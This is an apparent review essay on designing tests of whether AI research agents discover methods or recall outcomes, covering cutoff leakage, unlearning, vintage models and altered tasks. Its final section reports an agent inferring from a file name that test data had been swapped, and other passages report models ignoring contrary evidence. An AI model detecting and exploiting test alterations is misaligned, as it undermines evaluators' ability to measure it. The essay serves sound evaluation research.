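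On the yes-or-no questions, the models were close to guessing even for advances from before their cutoffs, so exposure to a result evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Wu and colleagues examined this by giving models web search for 500 of the advances. They call the improvement from searching only pre-cutoff material the *knowledge gap*, and the further improvement from unrestricted search the *forecasting gap*. For advances from before the cutoff, the knowledge gap was usually larger, so the models had failed to recall or use information that was already available. For later advances, the forecasting gap was often much larger. When GPT-5.4 predicted the dates of later advances, the forecasting gap was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the knowledge gap was 0.07.

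In a test on 100 advances in AI, people scored 67 percent on the choice of approach, while GPT-4o scored 40 percent with the same search results. But the people took the test after many of the advances had happened. Although the researchers told them to skip any they recognized, they may still have vaguely remembered that some method had caught on. Indirect leakage may therefore have raised the human score too.

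### What a model knew, was shown and could foresee

A study of drug development separates these sources of success more cleanly. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?*, Siu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked six open models which drug targets (the proteins a drug acts on) from a list would enter their first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year. For each target that did, the list included ten others that companies had already tested against related diseases.

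The models ranked the targets under three conditions. In one, they received only descriptions of the target and the disease. In another, they also received evidence from a biomedical database as it stood at the end of the previous year. In the third, the evidence came from the newest version of the database. The score is the chance that a real target ranks above one of the others, so guessing gives 0.5. These are simple averages over the six models:

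| Evidence given | Trials before the cutoff | Trials after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.747 | 0.740 |
| Up to the end of the previous year | 0.756 | 0.741 |
| Newest database | 0.867 | 0.884 |

When given no evidence, the models ranked targets far better than chance, and they did almost as well on trials from after their training cutoffs as on earlier ones. A pooled analysis estimated the change in score at −0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.035 to +0.021. Even a drop of 0.035 would be only about a seventh of the models' margin over chance, so most of that margin can't have come from remembering the trials. It didn't require much insight either, since counting how many related diseases each target had already been tested against scores 0.754 without a language model.

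Evidence from before the decision added little, and on problems from after the training cutoff it did not significantly help any model. The newest database helped a great deal, but for most of the real targets it included a record of the trial the model was supposed to predict. A researcher who saw only that result might have wrongly concluded that the models could predict the trials.

Siu and colleagues also checked for two of the confounds. The change was −0.008 when they used only the Llama models, whose cutoff is documented, and +0.012 when they left out the first year after each cutoff, when companies might have announced trials in advance. An earlier version of the study reported that performance declined over time, but the researchers had used later information to choose the incorrect answers, which made the early years easier. A ranking that used no model declined too. After they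 corrected the selection, the models' remaining decline was no longer significantly different from that of the trial count.

### What carries over to machine learning research

The proof about recency and leakage applies to any score with a fixed range, including FIRE-Bench's, so the presence or absence of a gap at the cutoff isn't enough to show whether a rediscovery test has leakage. Difference-in-differences can also be used, but a suitable control is hard to find because agents improve so quickly. A model old enough to have seen none of the papers may be unable to run most of the experiments.

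Looking for a sudden drop at the cutoff is less promising, because a research method becomes well known over years rather than within days, as an election result does. A model with a cutoff one month after the batch normalization paper might have seen the paper but none of the thousands of later documents that used the method. Leakage should therefore grow gradually with a paper's age at the cutoff, which makes it hard to tell apart from a gradual change in the problems' difficulty.

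The design of the drug-target study would work well for machine learning. An agent could attempt the same task without any literature, with papers published before the target paper, and with everything published since. In place of the trial count, the baseline would be a program that proposes the family of techniques that has won most often on similar problems. An agent that can't beat this program has shown little more than a general sense of what tends to work.

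The small effect of the cutoff on drug targets doesn't carry over to machine learning methods. A first trial may leave far fewer traces in training data than a famous machine learning result. The six models tested on drug targets were also fairly small and answered with a single word. The AI advances in the scientific forecasting study are closer to the subject, but the models there made predictions without running experiments, so the study doesn't measure how much knowing the outcome helps an agent that can test its guesses.

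For batch normalization itself, the comparison would require a model trained only on older text.

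## Taking the knowledge away

The batch normalization task is a fair test of discovery only if the model taking it is capable and doesn't know the method worked. A test maker can't get such a model by comparing problems from before and after a training cutoff, because every current model learned from text written long after 2015. The test maker could instead tell an ordinary model to ignore what it knows, remove the knowledge from its weights, or train a new model only on older text. Any of these might stop a model from reciting the paper, but it is harder to remove the knowledge that normalizing activations makes a network train faster.

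### Telling a model that it is an earlier year

The easiest option is to instruct the model to answer as if its training data ended on an earlier date. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this on three sets of questions.

| Subject | Questions | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 675 | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
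| Consequences of later events | 689 | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The success rates are averages over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, with two wordings of the instruction. For the first and last sets, the model chose between two answers and succeeded if the instruction made it switch. For word meanings, it succeeded if its definition moved closer to the older meaning.

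The Tokyo Olympics were due in 2020, but the pandemic delayed them until 2021. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so a model has to detect without a hint that its usual answer depends on an event after 2018. The models failed about four in five questions like this one.

A rediscovery task has the same form. The test maker asks the agent to make Inception train faster, without asking whether batch normalization works. The agent's knowledge of the method affects the outcome indirectly, by influencing what it tries first. An agent could follow the instruction well enough to deny having heard of batch normalization and still normalize activations out of habit.

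Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the last set. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 percent of the questions, depending on the wording, compared with 13 to 15 percent for DeepSeek-V3. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved the instruction by having the model first restate its cutoff in one sentence, then recall in another some relevant facts from before that date, with their years. On the questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5 to 66.4 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39.0 to 58.6 percent. These figures aren't comparable with the 19.2 percent in the earlier study, because Asai and colleagues used a selection of the questions and a different answer format.

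Asking GPT-4o to think step by step had the opposite effect, cutting its rate from 50.5 to 25.1 percent. Asai and colleagues suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up facts from after the cutoff. The same request made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, which already reasons before it answers. Research agents reason at length about every experiment, so their reasoning could bring up such facts too if they behave more like GPT-4o than gpt-oss-120b.

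Even the improved instruction would probably be too weak for a research run. Suppose an agent keeps to its cutoff in 66.4 percent of its choices and makes ten choices about what to try. If the choices were independent, it would use later knowledge at least once in 98 percent of runs. One use is enough, because the agent then sees from its experiment that normalization works and can rely on its own result afterward.

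The instruction can also make an agent deliberately avoid the answer. If the agent recognizes batch normalization as a method from after 2014 and leaves it until everything else has failed, it needs 32 tests in the basic search model. An agent that has never heard of it needs 16.5 on average, so the first agent's score would be too low. The Olympics question has a definite correct answer for someone in 2018, but a researcher in 2014 could reasonably have thought of normalizing activations. The agent would have to give the idea the probability it deserved at the time, which nobody knows.

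### Removing a result from the weights

*Machine unlearning* is further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, for example by making certain texts less probable. Researchers have developed it mostly to remove private data, copyrighted text and dangerous instructions. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using it to test whether a model can make discoveries. The test maker picks a known result, removes it from the model along with everything that directly supports it, and asks the model to derive it again from permitted starting points.

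Yang calls the removed material the result's *forget-closure*. It includes every statement, proof or program that contains the result, paraphrases of these, intermediate results that imply it, and longer chains of reasoning that lead to it. After the unlearning, the test maker looks for traces by asking about the result indirectly, examining the model's internal activations, and checking whether a little extra training brings the knowledge back. If no traces turn up and the model then derives the result, Yang counts this as evidence that the model can generate knowledge.

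This is much stricter than deleting a paper. For batch normalization, the list would include at least the following.

| What has to go | What it reveals | What else the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| The 2015 paper, textbook chapters, lectures and later studies of why the method works | The method, the size of the gain and the proposed explanations | Some general knowledge of how training works |
| Layer normalization and other later variants | That normalizing inside a network helps | The standard design of a language model |
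| Programs that use normalization layers by default | Where to put the step, and that people rely on it | Working examples of most modern image classifiers |
| Settings that depend on normalization, such as high learning rates | That something keeps the activations under control | Practical knowledge of how to train a deep network |

Some traces are easy to overlook. A layer usually adds a learned constant to each unit's output, but programmers leave it out when batch normalization comes next, because subtracting the mean would cancel it. If the test maker removed every mention of normalization from the model's knowledge of these programs, the missing constants would still be a clue that something was there.

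The later variants are the hardest to deal with. Layer normalization computes the mean and variance over the units in a layer for one example, while batch normalization computes them over the examples in a mini-batch for one unit. A model that still knows about layer normalization already knows that normalizing inside the network helps, and only needs to change what it averages over. If the test maker removes layer normalization too, the model no longer knows how people build language models and may have trouble writing any modern network. An agent that can't get Inception to train will fail the task, but that failure isn't evidence about its ability to discover.

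The test maker also has to decide which earlier results to remove as supporting results and which to leave in as permitted starting points, and the difficulty of the test depends heavily on that choice. For example, the older finding that normalizing the input data speeds up training leads fairly directly to batch normalization, so Yang's definition, read strictly, would require removing it. But Ioffe and Szegedy knew of that finding, and a model without it would face a harder problem than they did.

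Yang argues that if the model fails after unlearning, it depended on stored fragments. That follows only if the unlearning did no other damage, which Yang proposes to check with unrelated benchmarks of general knowledge. A closer check would be to remove a different method that appears about as often in the training data but is irrelevant to training Inception. If the model can still train Inception after that, general damage is a less likely explanation for its failure when the original method is removed.

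Yang's paper proposes the experiment but does not run it. It suggests starting with a theorem that a proof-checking program can verify, or with the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a fast way of finding a word in a text. These would be easier than batch normalization, since a string-matching algorithm is fairly self-contained and removing it should leave most other programming knowledge intact.

Current unlearning methods probably couldn't meet the standard even there. According to the research Yang reviews, models can often reconstruct a removed fact through another chain of reasoning, and brief retraining or a suitable prompt can bring back content that seemed gone. In such cases the unlearning suppressed the knowledge without removing it. A model might stop producing the words "batch normalization" but still write code that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The supplied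 Inception code and the agent's own notes could also act as reminders during a long run.

Unlearning can overshoot, as an instruction can. Training that makes a method less probable can push its probability below what a model that had never learned about the method would assign. The model will then avoid a reasonable idea that a researcher in 2014 might have tried.

### Models trained only on old text

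A model that was never trained on the later text has no knowledge of it to suppress. The AI researcher Owain Evans calls such models "vintage" and argues for them in the talk *Vintage Large Language Models*. One proposed use is to train a model on text up to 1989 and see whether it can reinvent later ideas that people know to be good, including the web, quantum computing and the transformer (the network design behind current language models). Another is to use a model to measure how surprising a new idea is, given everything written before it.

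Evans sees data and cost as the main obstacles. A leading model might need 50 trillion words and more than $200 million to train. Much of the best scientific text from past decades survives, but there is far less old text in total. Evans therefore suggests training a weaker model only on clean old text and having it write variations of that text for a stronger model to learn from. A cheaper substitute is to label every training document with its date and ask an ordinary model to write as of a given year. But that model's weights would still contain the later knowledge, so it could leak in the same way as with an instruction.

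Knowledge from after the cutoff date can get into a vintage model too. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. An earlier, smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The larger one has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can come from misdated documents or from modern introductions and footnotes in old books.

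In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report that their model knew about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to series of publications that the library catalog had dated by their first volume, so later volumes got through the filter.

They also measured how common leaks were by asking several historical models about 1,744 events and having a modern model grade the answers. By the looser of their two standards, Talkie gave correct information about 53.3 percent of events from before its cutoff and 0.9 percent of later ones. The best-performing version of the 1913 model on the stricter standard scored 20.3 and 0.6 percent. Leaks are therefore rare, though the 1913 model's rate looks low partly because the model recalls little overall. The questions described each event, so they could detect only facts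 that a model can produce when asked directly. Luo and colleagues note that social values from after 1913 could have leaked without showing up. A general sense of which techniques work could also leak undetected.

Leaks can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade Talkie's answers at this stage, and a smaller version of Talkie began writing in the style of modern internet lists. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing each answer their model learned from to contain only words from a pre-1913 source passage and a short list of common function words.

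### Can old models rediscover physics?

Much of the interest in these models comes from the question of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues attribute the question to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. They also suggest testing Talkie on inventions from after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. Neither their report nor the one on the 1913 model includes a successful rediscovery in physics.

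Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, but every correct solution was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most interesting case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is slight evidence that the model understands inverse functions, but the task is far easier than deriving a theory of gravity.

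*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) took the easier approach of hiding names from an ordinary model, much as Mishra and colleagues removed telltale terms from their problem statements. The model, which had 20 billion parameters, had to pick which of two rival explanations was a reinterpretation, as Einstein's was of Lorentz's theory of the ether. It was right 87 percent of the time with the real names and 48 percent with meaningless labels in their place. The study concludes that the model behaved as if it were recalling the answers.

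The details don't fit that conclusion very well. Two of the five episodes were invented for the study, so the model presumably had no history to recall, yet its accuracy on them fell from 83 to 25 percent when the names were hidden. On the Einstein episode it stayed at 100 percent. Replacing the names probably also removed meaning that the model needed to judge the explanations. With only five episodes, the study can't separate the effect of losing that meaning from the effect of losing recall.

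### Yearly models from 2013 to 2024

A cutoff in 1913 or 1930 is far too early for machine learning. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a network with about 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text in order of date, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. (The abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research version mentions monthly checkpoints, but the full paper describes yearly ones.) The December 2014 checkpoint should contain no information about the batch normalization paper, and later checkpoints should contain progressively more. The same series covers the introduction of the transformer in 2017 and many other discoveries.

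The table compares the last of these checkpoints with the older-text models and with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of about the same size. In one test, the model chooses how a description of an everyday situation continues, and in the other it answers difficult school science questions. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on both.

| Model | Parameters | Text ends | Everyday situations | School science |
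|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues' model | 7.2 billion | 1913 | 36.1% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 | 49.8% | 35.6% |
| Kelly and colleagues' model | 4 billion | 2024 | 72.2% | 35.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | No date limit | 76.0% | 54.9% |

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the performance lost to a strict cutoff is mostly a matter of scale. That is plausible for everyday situations, where their model scores close to Gemma, but on the science questions the model is 20 points behind. Both comparisons use the 2024 checkpoint. If the training tokens are spread evenly over the twelve years, the December 2014 checkpoint was trained on only about 170 billion and is probably weaker.

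A model like this almost certainly can't do machine learning research by itself. After further training (fine-tuning) on examples of instructions and answers, the 2024 checkpoint averaged 31.3 percent on a test of following simple instructions, such as keeping to a length limit or including certain words. It can take in only 2,048 tokens (around 1,500 words) at a time, and a training program with its error messages can easily be longer. Without hints, agents running on far stronger models recovered little of the speed-up on the GPT-2 records. If the December 2014 checkpoint failed the Inception task, that would show only that the model is weak.

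Kelly and colleagues used their models for a finance task that only requires turning news articles into numbers that help predict stock returns. Portfolios built with the yearly checkpoints did about as well as those built with the 2024 checkpoint, whose training data included text written after the articles. Later knowledge apparently gave little advantage in that task, but it should matter more when a task has a single famous answer.

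The fine-tuned versions may know about later methods anyway. About half of their fine-tuning examples are coding and math problems, which are the same for every year. Kelly and colleagues had a modern model remove examples containing facts that could become outdated, but told it to keep programming tutorials and stable technical facts. Their instructions include a statement about React 18, a web programming tool from 2022, as an example of what to keep. A tutorial that builds an image classifier with batch normalization could therefore pass the filter and teach the method to a model whose main training data ends in 2014. The versions without fine-tuning avoid this problem but are worse at following instructions.

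### What a dated model could measure

No published study appears to have tested whether these models can rediscover a machine learning method. They could still be used for the simpler task of measuring how likely a model is to suggest a technique before and after the technique has succeeded. That would help estimate how much of a model's confidence in the technique comes from general principles and how much comes from knowing that it worked.

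Suppose a researcher asks the December 2014 and December 2018 checkpoints many times how to make a deep network train faster. If 5 percent of the earlier model's suggestions involve normalizing activations, it needs 20 suggestions on average to reach the idea. If 60 percent of the later model's suggestions do, it needs fewer than two. The probability has grown twelvefold, which corresponds to about 3.6 bits of information.

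Some of that increase would come from four more years of training, since a better model generally gives more sensible suggestions. The researcher could estimate this part from techniques that were equally plausible in 2014 but never caught on. If their probabilities doubled over the same period, general improvement would account for about one of the 3.6 bits. Yearly checkpoints suit this comparison because they come from a single training run. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which used Talkie to study how people picture the past, points out that no available modern model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff.

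Two other series of models could serve as a check. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of historical Polish, describes TiMaGPT, a set of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022. *SciTBERT* (2026) introduces yearly models trained on scientific and technological text. Each model is trained from scratch to fill in missing words, so it can't write a program. But a researcher could give it a sentence about speeding up training, with the key verb left out, and measure the probability it assigns to "normalize."

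Kelly and colleagues' model may also be able to learn to predict outcomes. Qwen3-8B, which is about twice its size, learned to pick the better of two ideas from published comparisons. A researcher could train the December 2014 checkpoint on comparisons published before 2015 and test it on later ones. A good result couldn't come from having read the outcomes, but a poor one would be hard to interpret because the checkpoint is probably a much weaker starting point than Qwen3-8B.

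A full rediscovery test would need a much larger model. The 4-billion-parameter run took about 28,000 GPU-hours. If training time grows in proportion to both parameters and the amount of text, a model with 100 billion parameters and ten times as much text would take about 6.7 million GPU-hours. There may not be enough text for a 2014 cutoff, since the web collection Kelly and colleagues used holds 15 trillion tokens for all of 2013 to 2025.

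The software would have to be old too. Current machine learning libraries include a batch normalization layer, so an agent could find the method by listing the library's functions. A model trained on text up to 2014 also wouldn't know how to use those libraries.

Evans suggests that vintage models could hand some of their work to current ones. For example, a vintage model could choose which change to test while a modern coding agent writes the program. But the modern agent has learned the details of the published method in training. If the vintage model proposed a crude form of normalization, the agent might add the learned scale and shift or raise the learning rate without being asked. It might also put less work into fixing an idea that it had learned was a failure. The test maker would have to make the agent implement each proposal literally and check that it took as much care over the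 bad ideas as over the good ones.

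## Altered tasks in which the successful technique fails

Removing outcome knowledge from a capable model is difficult, so a test maker might leave the knowledge in place and change the problem. An *altered task* looks like a familiar problem, but one condition is changed so that the technique that historically succeeded fails and a different one works. An agent that follows its experimental results will drop the famous technique and find the replacement, while one that relies on memory will keep returning to the famous technique. Outcome knowledge helps on the original problem and misleads on the altered one, so the difference between the two scores gives an idea of how much the original score depended on that knowledge.

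### Batch normalization with two images at a time

Batch normalization works well only if each mini-batch is large enough to give a good estimate of the mean and variance. If the unit that produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four photographs processes them in a single mini-batch, the four normalized values are all different. If the photographs are split into two pairs instead, 2 and 4 become −1 and 1, and so do 6 and 8. Any two different numbers would give the same result, so the unit passes on only which photograph in the pair had the higher activation. Layers that also average over positions within each picture lose less information, but their estimates still become noisy when mini-batches are small.

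Wu and He (2018), in *Group Normalization*, measured the damage on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and tested their own alternative, group normalization. Each layer of such a network has many channels, each recording where one kind of pattern appears in the picture. Group normalization splits the channels into groups and computes the mean and variance separately for each group in each picture, so the calculation doesn't depend on the size of the mini-batch.

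| Images per GPU | Error with batch normalization | Error with group normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23.6% | 24.1% |
| 16 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 8 | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| 2 | 34.7% | 24.1% |

At 32 images, batch normalization is slightly better. At 2 images, its error is 10.6 points higher.

A test maker could therefore take the Inception task and allow only two images per GPU. The results on ResNet-50 don't guarantee that this would work, because they measure final error on a different network, and the comparison at two images doesn't include a network with no normalization. The test maker would also have to decide how to handle workarounds. Wu and He mention that programmers can compute the mean and variance across several GPUs, which brings back the large mini-batch. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) keeps the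 error low at two images by using running averages instead of statistics from a single mini-batch.

### Mirrored hands and shuffled pixels

Other alterations have predictable effects. Programmers often add mirror images to a set of training photographs, since a mirrored cat is still a cat. But if the task is to tell left hands from right hands, a mirrored left hand looks like a right hand and still has the label "left". If the program mirrors half of the pictures at random and both hands are equally common, every picture that looks like a right hand has an even chance of being labeled "left", so the network can't learn to do better than guessing. Removing the mirroring or swapping the label of each mirrored picture fixes the problem.

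A convolutional network moves small filters across a picture, which works because neighboring pixels usually belong to the same object. A test maker can move every pixel to a new position, using the same random rearrangement for all pictures. The pictures still contain all their information, but each filter now covers unrelated pixels. A fully connected network, in which every unit has a separate weight for each pixel, doesn't use the positions, so the rearrangement doesn't affect it. The test maker has to check whether it then beats the convolutional network. An agent could also notice which pixels tend to have similar values, reconstruct the original layout and go back to convolution. That would deserve full credit, even though convolution is the famous technique.

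### Building and scoring a pair

The design has five steps:

1. Choose a known problem and change one condition. Keep the code, data, instructions and measure of success the same wherever possible.
2. Run every candidate technique on both versions, several times each. The old winner must win on the original and lose on the altered version, where something else must win.
3. Make another version with a harmless change, under which the old winner still works. If agents do worse on this version too, they have trouble with unfamiliar details in general.
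4. Give agents the same budget on every version, and start each run with no record of the others.
5. Record every experiment in order, as well as the final result.

With 32 candidates and five one-hour runs of each, the second step takes 320 GPU-hours per pair.

Suppose an agent needs 2 GPU-hours on the original task and 20 on the altered one, while a searcher with no knowledge of the outcome needs an average of 16.5 on each. The agent looks about eight times as efficient as the searcher on the original task, but slightly less efficient on the altered one. Its advantage evidently came from expecting the right technique, since better experiments would have helped on both tasks.

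Other pairs of results would suggest different explanations:

| Hours on the original | Hours on the altered task | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 | 16.5 | The agent has no useful expectations about either version |
| 2 | 17 | It tries the old winner first and drops it after one failure |
| 2 | 20 | It tests the old winner about four times before searching elsewhere |
| 2 | 2 | It understands why the change matters, or knows the outcome of the altered task too |

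The new winner should come from a different family of techniques. Suppose four of the 32 candidates are kinds of normalization and group normalization wins the altered task. An agent that remembers only that normalization helps will test batch normalization, see it fail and try the other three, finding the winner in 3 hours on average. It would seem to have adapted quickly, but its speed would come mostly from outcome knowledge, which narrowed the search to four candidates.

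Search times also vary a lot by chance. After one wasted test, the number of further tests is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 31, with a standard deviation of about 9. Detecting a 3-hour excess over the expected 17 hours with 80 percent power would take about 70 altered tasks. Counting how often an agent retests the old winner is less noisy, because the count doesn't depend on where the new winner is in the agent's list.

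### When trying the old winner is reasonable

A sensible researcher would also start with a technique that has worked on nearly every similar problem. Trying it once takes little effort, and its failure isn't a sign of bad judgment. An evaluation that penalized every agent for starting with batch normalization would favor agents that know less.

The agent's response to the failure matters more, but some persistence can be justified. With the error rates used earlier, an agent that starts 90 percent sure of batch normalization should move on only after four negative results. Four tests of batch normalization and a search that takes 16 hours on average add up to 20 hours, so the agent in the example may have done exactly what the evidence justified. If every test had given a clear answer, the agent would have wasted three hours.

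The hours alone aren't enough to settle this, so the agent should state its probabilities before and after each experiment. An agent that goes from 90 to 85 percent after a negative result, when it should drop to 67, gives the evidence too little weight. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar procedure to test how well agents discover scientific laws. Before each experiment, the agent must state at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the result each one predicts.

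The agent's starting probability can also be wrong. A researcher who reads that only two images fit on each GPU should already doubt that batch normalization will work well. A starting probability of 90 percent under those conditions suggests that the agent has learned that the method works but not which conditions it needs.

An agent that keeps working on batch normalization may also be trying to repair it, for example by computing the statistics across several GPUs. Repair is a reasonable response to failure, and the experiment record distinguishes it from repetition because each experiment changes something that could explain the last result. Scoring is easier when the task is altered so that no repair can make the technique work.

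Agents often seem to respond poorly to contrary evidence. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that, on tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the records and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26 percent. These tasks weren't altered, so the figures can't show whether outcome knowledge was the cause.

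### Altered arithmetic and mathematics

Researchers have used altered tasks for years outside machine learning research. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested the original GPT-4 on familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. It got 98.2 percent of two-digit additions right in base 10, but only 38.6 percent in base 9, where the digits stop at 8. The model mostly understood the rule, since 90 percent of the time it could name the next number in base 9. It did better in base 8 (60.2 percent) and base 16 (74.0 percent), which are more common in writing about computers. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its base 9 accuracy rose to 88.4 percent, so it had the ability but didn't apply it reliably without examples.

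In these tasks, the general procedure still works and only the details change. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) came closer to the design described here. Huang, Guo and colleagues edited 279 hard problems from high school mathematics competitions in two ways. Both edits were small and changed the answer, but only one made the original method of solution fail.

One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen from ten at a round table are sitting next to one another, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three speak in a set order, and the problem asks for the probability that the second speaker is sitting next to both of the others. This is 1/36, because the second speaker has to be the person in the middle. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

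OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3 percent of the original problems, 95.0 percent of those with a harmless edit and 78.5 percent of those edited so that the original method no longer worked. Unfamiliar numbers therefore don't explain the drop, but greater difficulty could, because Huang and colleagues deliberately made the second kind of edit require harder mathematics. They read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40 percent to memorization, such as using the old method without checking whether it still applied. If that small sample is representative, most of the errors had other causes.

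### Altered laws of physics

Tests of equation discovery have a similar history. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-SRBench* that models reached the right form of well-known physics equations within a few attempts, which suggested recall. They built 239 harder problems, of which 111 rearrange a known equation to solve for a different variable and 128 combine familiar terms with invented ones. They also removed rearranged problems that a model could solve without seeing the data. The best system, using models that are now very old, found the correct form for 31.5 percent of the rearranged equations and 28.1 percent of those with invented terms.

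A rearranged equation is still true, so a model can recall the original and do the algebra. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *NewtonBench*. *A-SR* (2026), which evaluates its own system on the rearranged problems, also says that these problems can keep recognizable patterns.

Zheng and colleagues changed the laws themselves, for example by changing a squared term to a cubed one. They made 108 altered laws from 12 real ones and put each into three experimental setups, making 324 tasks. The agent chooses the experiments and must work out the law. GPT-5 did best, finding the correct form of the law in 72.9 percent of tasks. Its success rate was 92.4 percent for the least altered laws on their own and 29.9 percent for the most altered laws inside a complicated system. The main results include no unaltered laws, so they don't establish how many failures came from the agent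 expecting the real law.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models in 22 simulated worlds with different physics, and the strongest passed only half. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes 14 scenes that each change one law and, as a control, a room with ordinary physics.

Zhao and colleagues give the most complete comparison. They paired each real law with an altered one and checked that neither could predict its partner's data. In one version, the agent receives both formulas and has to decide which governs the data. In the other, it has to find the formula itself. The table shows how often four of the nine models submitted the exact formula for famous historical laws, based on four experiments the researchers chose.

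| Model | Real law, formulas given | Altered law, formulas given | Real law, no formulas | Altered law, no formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 0% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws may keep models from accepting altered ones. That could explain why the weaker models' success rates roughly halved on the altered laws when they had both formulas. It doesn't fit the two strongest models, which accepted the altered law about as often as the real one once it was on the list.

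The zeros in the last column probably have another cause, which is that four experiments are enough to confirm a familiar law but may not be enough to determine a strange one. GPT-6 Astra's most common failure was not finding the exact equation. Strong models tended to fit the data with polynomials, which follows the evidence even though it scores zero.

The study also includes laws from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models are less likely to know. On these, the nine models' average success without formulas fell from 17.0 percent for the real laws to 8.6 percent for the altered ones. Alteration seems to make a problem harder even when a model has little outcome knowledge to mislead it. The researchers altered the historical and recent laws in different ways, so one can't simply subtract this drop from the drop for the historical laws.

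### Reversed data in biology

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, give better evidence that knowledge can override experiments. They took 18 questions about measurements of gene activity in single cells, such as which cell type uses a certain gene most. They edited the data so that a different answer became correct, and confirmed each edit with a statistic they had chosen in advance. They also made edits that left the correct answer unchanged, such as reordering the cells.

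Three Claude models averaged 95 percent on the original data, but they still averaged 83 percent with no data. They gave the same answer after 98 percent of the harmless edits. When the data pointed to a different answer, they gave that answer in 61 percent of runs and kept the original in 30 percent. In most of the runs where they kept the original answer, the models never mentioned a conflict between the data and established facts, which might give a biologist good reasons to distrust the data.

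Zhang and Li then replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the tasks. Without data, accuracy fell from 87 to 27 percent, close to chance. With the original data, accuracy hardly changed, so the models could still do the analysis. With the reversed data, the share of runs that followed the data rose from 58 to 93 percent. Knowing what the genes usually do had apparently stopped the models from acting on evidence they could read, though the codes may have removed other cues too.

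Models that know more may be less likely to follow reversed data. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the fewest questions without data, 74 percent, and followed the reversed data most often, in 72 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 89 percent without data and followed the reversal in 52 percent of runs. The comparison covers only a few models, so it is weak evidence for a trend.

In the same study, language models that graded the runs against the original answer usually gave lower scores to runs that followed the changed data. In an altered machine learning task, batch normalization's reputation could lead a grader to the same mistake, so a program should measure the result directly.

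### How altered tasks can mislead

An altered task can be so unnatural that failing it is only weak evidence of poor research ability. Nobody stores photographs with their pixels in random order, so a good researcher might not think of that possibility. Small mini-batches are a much more natural change. Wu and He point out that programs that find objects in large pictures can often fit only one or two images on each GPU.

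However, the more natural a change is, the more likely it is that somebody has already tried it and published the result. *Batch Group Normalization* (2020) is one of several papers that report batch normalization's failure at small mini-batches, and group normalization is also well known. Any current model has probably learned about both the original success and the failure. If it goes straight to group normalization when it sees "two images per GPU," it may be recalling the failure just as it recalled the success. The example is useful for explaining the design, but a real test would need conditions whose effects nobody has published.

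An agent can also notice that a task has been altered. An unusual limit in the instructions suggests that the limit matters, so the test maker should present it in the same way as the ordinary settings or let the agent discover it from the data. Edited files can contain clues too. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, one agent inferred from a file name stored inside a compressed file that they had swapped some data. Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program.

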